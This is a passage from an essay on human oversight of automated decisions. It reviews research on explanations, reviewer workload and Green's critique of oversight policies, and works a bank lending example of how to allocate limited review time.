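Some screeners still thought for themselves when given reasons. When the AI recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen reasons. But the screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed may have looked harder for evidence.

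An explanation can also draw a person's attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to assess. They liked having explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less of the AI's advice. A loan officer could spend his five minutes reading a paragraph about the score and never look at the card statement.

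People may also avoid explanations that could cost them money. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. If a bank pays its officers for low default rates, they may therefore open neither the file nor the explanation.

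Another approach is to show evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which used house prices, people drew on the evidence more often with this design than when they also got a recommendation. When the evidence was misleading, though, many relied on it and got the wrong answer. A later test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), had less encouraging results but still describes the idea as promising. Neither design would help if all the evidence came from the record with the missing card limit.

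### Fewer cases and better screens

The direct remedy for overload is to give people fewer cases. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrating on borderline answers. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches, not which one catches the most errors.

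More time doesn't guarantee more judgement, particularly from an officer who skips files out of habit. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment followed wrong advice just as often without a countdown as with one.

A light caseload isn't always enough to keep people interested, either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the workload mostly tolerable, but the task was repetitive and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

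The researchers then changed the tutors' screens. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, because they didn't see it affect the assistant or the students. The study had only eight tutors, so it can't establish how well these changes would work elsewhere, and it focused on the experience of the work rather than how many errors the tutors caught.

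Loan officers similarly never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. A bank could at least tell them how many seeded errors they caught last month and show them the ones they missed. Barot describes research by Mozannar and colleagues (2022) that supports this kind of training. People who were taught with examples of a system being right and wrong, including cases where it was confident but wrong, became better at deciding when to rely on it. An officer might learn more from a dozen files with missing card limits than from a general warning about automation bias.

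### Prescribing the response

It is reasonable for an organisation to want people to act on an output without judging it when the output is reliable and stopping to question it would do more harm than the occasional error. TCAS advisories to pilots meet both conditions. An alarm from an early-warning system like Petrov's is urgent but too unreliable to act on without judgement.

When an organisation prescribes the response, the people who write the rule make the judgement in advance. They have to decide what staff should do when the output conflicts with another instruction, which the regulations left unclear before the Überlingen collision. They also have to tell staff that their job is to carry out the response, train them to do it, and accept the blame if the rule is wrong. It would be dishonest for the organisation to later call the same staff a safeguard against errors.

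People who follow a procedure may still understand it. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) found that people made better decisions with aids that set out a strategy. The improvement could have come from understanding why the strategy worked or from mere compliance. The researchers doubt that people simply felt they had to obey, because one experiment presented the aid as advice. Staff who know the reason for a rule are better able to notice a case it doesn't fit.

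The main argument against prescribing a response is that it combines the weaknesses of people and software. A rule covers only what its writers foresaw, and people carry it out imperfectly. Even by the more generous measure, just over half of the pilots in the European radar data responded correctly. If a machine can carry out the response, an organisation needs another reason to employ a person, such as their ability to handle emergencies the rule doesn't cover.

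A bank has little reason to give its staff a rule like "refuse every score under 640". A loan decision doesn't have to be made in five seconds, and software could follow the rule more consistently. It would make more sense to prescribe a response to a known fault, such as "if the record has no card limit, ask the applicant for a statement before deciding".

### Removing the person

If a fair test shows that officers catch almost no errors, or create as many as they correct, they aren't improving the decisions. The bank can then remove them from this step and use their time elsewhere. It would also stop telling applicants that a person had considered their case.

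An organisation can remove the person from one step and keep a person at the next. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, either an AI or a sonographer, the specialist who normally does this work, made the first assessment of a heart scan, and a cardiologist then reviewed it. The cardiologists spent less time reviewing the AI's assessments than the sonographers' and made substantial changes to them less often.

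The trial suggests that the cardiologists made fewer changes because the AI's first assessments were better, not because they deferred to it. The trial was blinded to keep them from knowing which assessments came from the AI, and their conclusions were also closer to those that cardiologists had previously reached about the same scans. This doesn't show that a hospital could remove the cardiologist as well.

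Removing the loan officer has drawbacks even if he never opens a file. He might have noticed if every score one morning was zero, and he could have objected if the bank asked him to do something indefensible. The bank therefore needs programmed checks and a member of staff with the power to halt the process. Some decisions also need a person for reasons other than accuracy. Most people would object to software sentencing a defendant, even if its sentences matched a judge's.

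The legal right to human review of automated decisions also has a weakness. Green points out that it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. The woman with the misreported card limit would have a better chance of challenging her refusal if the letter listed the main data behind the decision, including "card limit: not reported".

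The person who reviews her complaint could also start clicking automatically. But the reviewer would have an advantage over the original officer, because the complainant can send in the card statement and explain what is wrong.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues more broadly that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. He surveyed 41 policies and related documents on government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He concludes that most evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies promise. The policies then give the public false reassurance and let agency leaders and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff.

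One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may never change any. He thinks the court should have examined whether the score was good enough and whether it should be used in sentencing at all.

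In another example, Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green places more of the blame on the chief and the vendors, who chose to use such a system.

Green would replace the assumption that oversight works with two requirements. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The agency would then have to let the public review that justification, and could not use the algorithm without approval. Green also considers how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make decisions that need little discretion mostly or entirely by itself. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm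 is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.

Removing the algorithm is a legitimate option that a bank or agency may overlook once it has paid for the system. In the heart-sound trial, for example, when the AI was right no more than 60 per cent of the time, people did better before they saw its recommendation than after.

One reply to Green is that the evidence shows oversight failing under particular conditions, which can change. Green accepts that better designs could help and cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the clinicians rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations, so they were a poor safeguard but much better than none.

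His alternative also has limits. Officials who approve algorithms can also start approving them without scrutiny, especially if each agency submits hundreds of pages of technical evidence. And a review of the whole system can show that missing card limits are a problem, but it doesn't provide an individual applicant's limit.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would help to legitimise systems that are unjust in themselves. This is a serious objection to overseeing police surveillance, if the surveillance is unjust however accurate it becomes. It has less force for ordinary lending, where much of the harm comes from incorrect decisions. In lending, his criticism is a strong objection to a rule that only requires an officer to be present, but a much weaker one to a rule that requires the bank to show how many errors its officers catch.

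### Where to spend 100 hours

Suppose the bank's system produces 10,000 decisions a month, of which 400 are wrong. As before, 200 of the errors are among the 500 customers of a card issuer that doesn't report limits, and the other 200 are among the remaining 9,500. When the bank tested its officers with seeded errors, they caught 60 per cent of wrong outputs in five-minute reviews and reversed one right output in 160.

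Reviewing every case would take 833 hours, but the bank has only 100. If it divided those hours evenly, each case would get 36 seconds. Suppose a second test shows that officers working at this speed catch 5 per cent of the errors and reverse nothing. The officers could instead spend five minutes on each of 1,200 cases.

| Use of 100 hours | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs reversed | Errors left |
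|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases, 36 seconds each | 20 | 0 | 380 |
| Random sample of 1,200, five minutes each | About 29 | About 7 | About 378 |
| The 500 customers with missing limits and a random 700 others, five minutes each | About 129 | About 6 | About 277 |

The third plan removes more than five times as many errors as either of the others. But the bank has to know about the card issuer first, and it can find out from the random sample. About half of the 29 corrections in that sample would concern this issuer's customers, although they make up only 5 per cent of the cases.

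The bank could also send officers the cases in which the score is close to 640. That would help with applicants whose risk is hard to judge, but it would leave out the woman who scored 612. The model's uncertainty about her is low because nothing in its calculation reflects the missing limit. If the bank selects cases only by the model's uncertainty, it will miss errors where that uncertainty is low.

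When software decides which cases a person sees, the cases it keeps get no human review. Barot considers this incompatible with the GDPR and the AI Act unless the organisation adds further human involvement. That seems too strong where the law permits the automated decision. But the bank would still have to treat the 8,800 unreviewed cases as automated decisions and give those applicants the safeguards, even though a person reviews the other 1,200.

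Whether the bank should pay for more hours depends on what errors cost. Suppose a five-minute review costs $5 and each wrong decision costs the bank and the applicant a combined $400. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the average benefit of a review is

$400 × (0.6*p* − (1 − *p*)/160).

A review is worth about $94.50 for customers with missing limits and only $2.60 for the others, so the bank should read all 500 files in the first group. Reading every file seems worthwhile only when the two groups are averaged together. Across all 10,000 cases, *p* is 4 per cent and a review is worth $7.20. Reviewing the random 700 costs about $1,700 more than it saves, but it helps the bank find out about the next card issuer that stops reporting limits.

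The answer depends on the $400 assumed for a wrong decision. If a wrong decision cost more than about $770, reading every file would save money, even for the 9,500. A wrongly refused mortgage or medical claim could easily cost a family that much.

The bank can do better still by fixing the known fault. If its software stopped whenever a limit was missing and requested a card statement from the applicant, it might prevent most of those 200 errors from reaching an officer. The officers could then spend nearly all of their 100 hours checking a random sample for errors that nobody yet knows how to describe in a rule.
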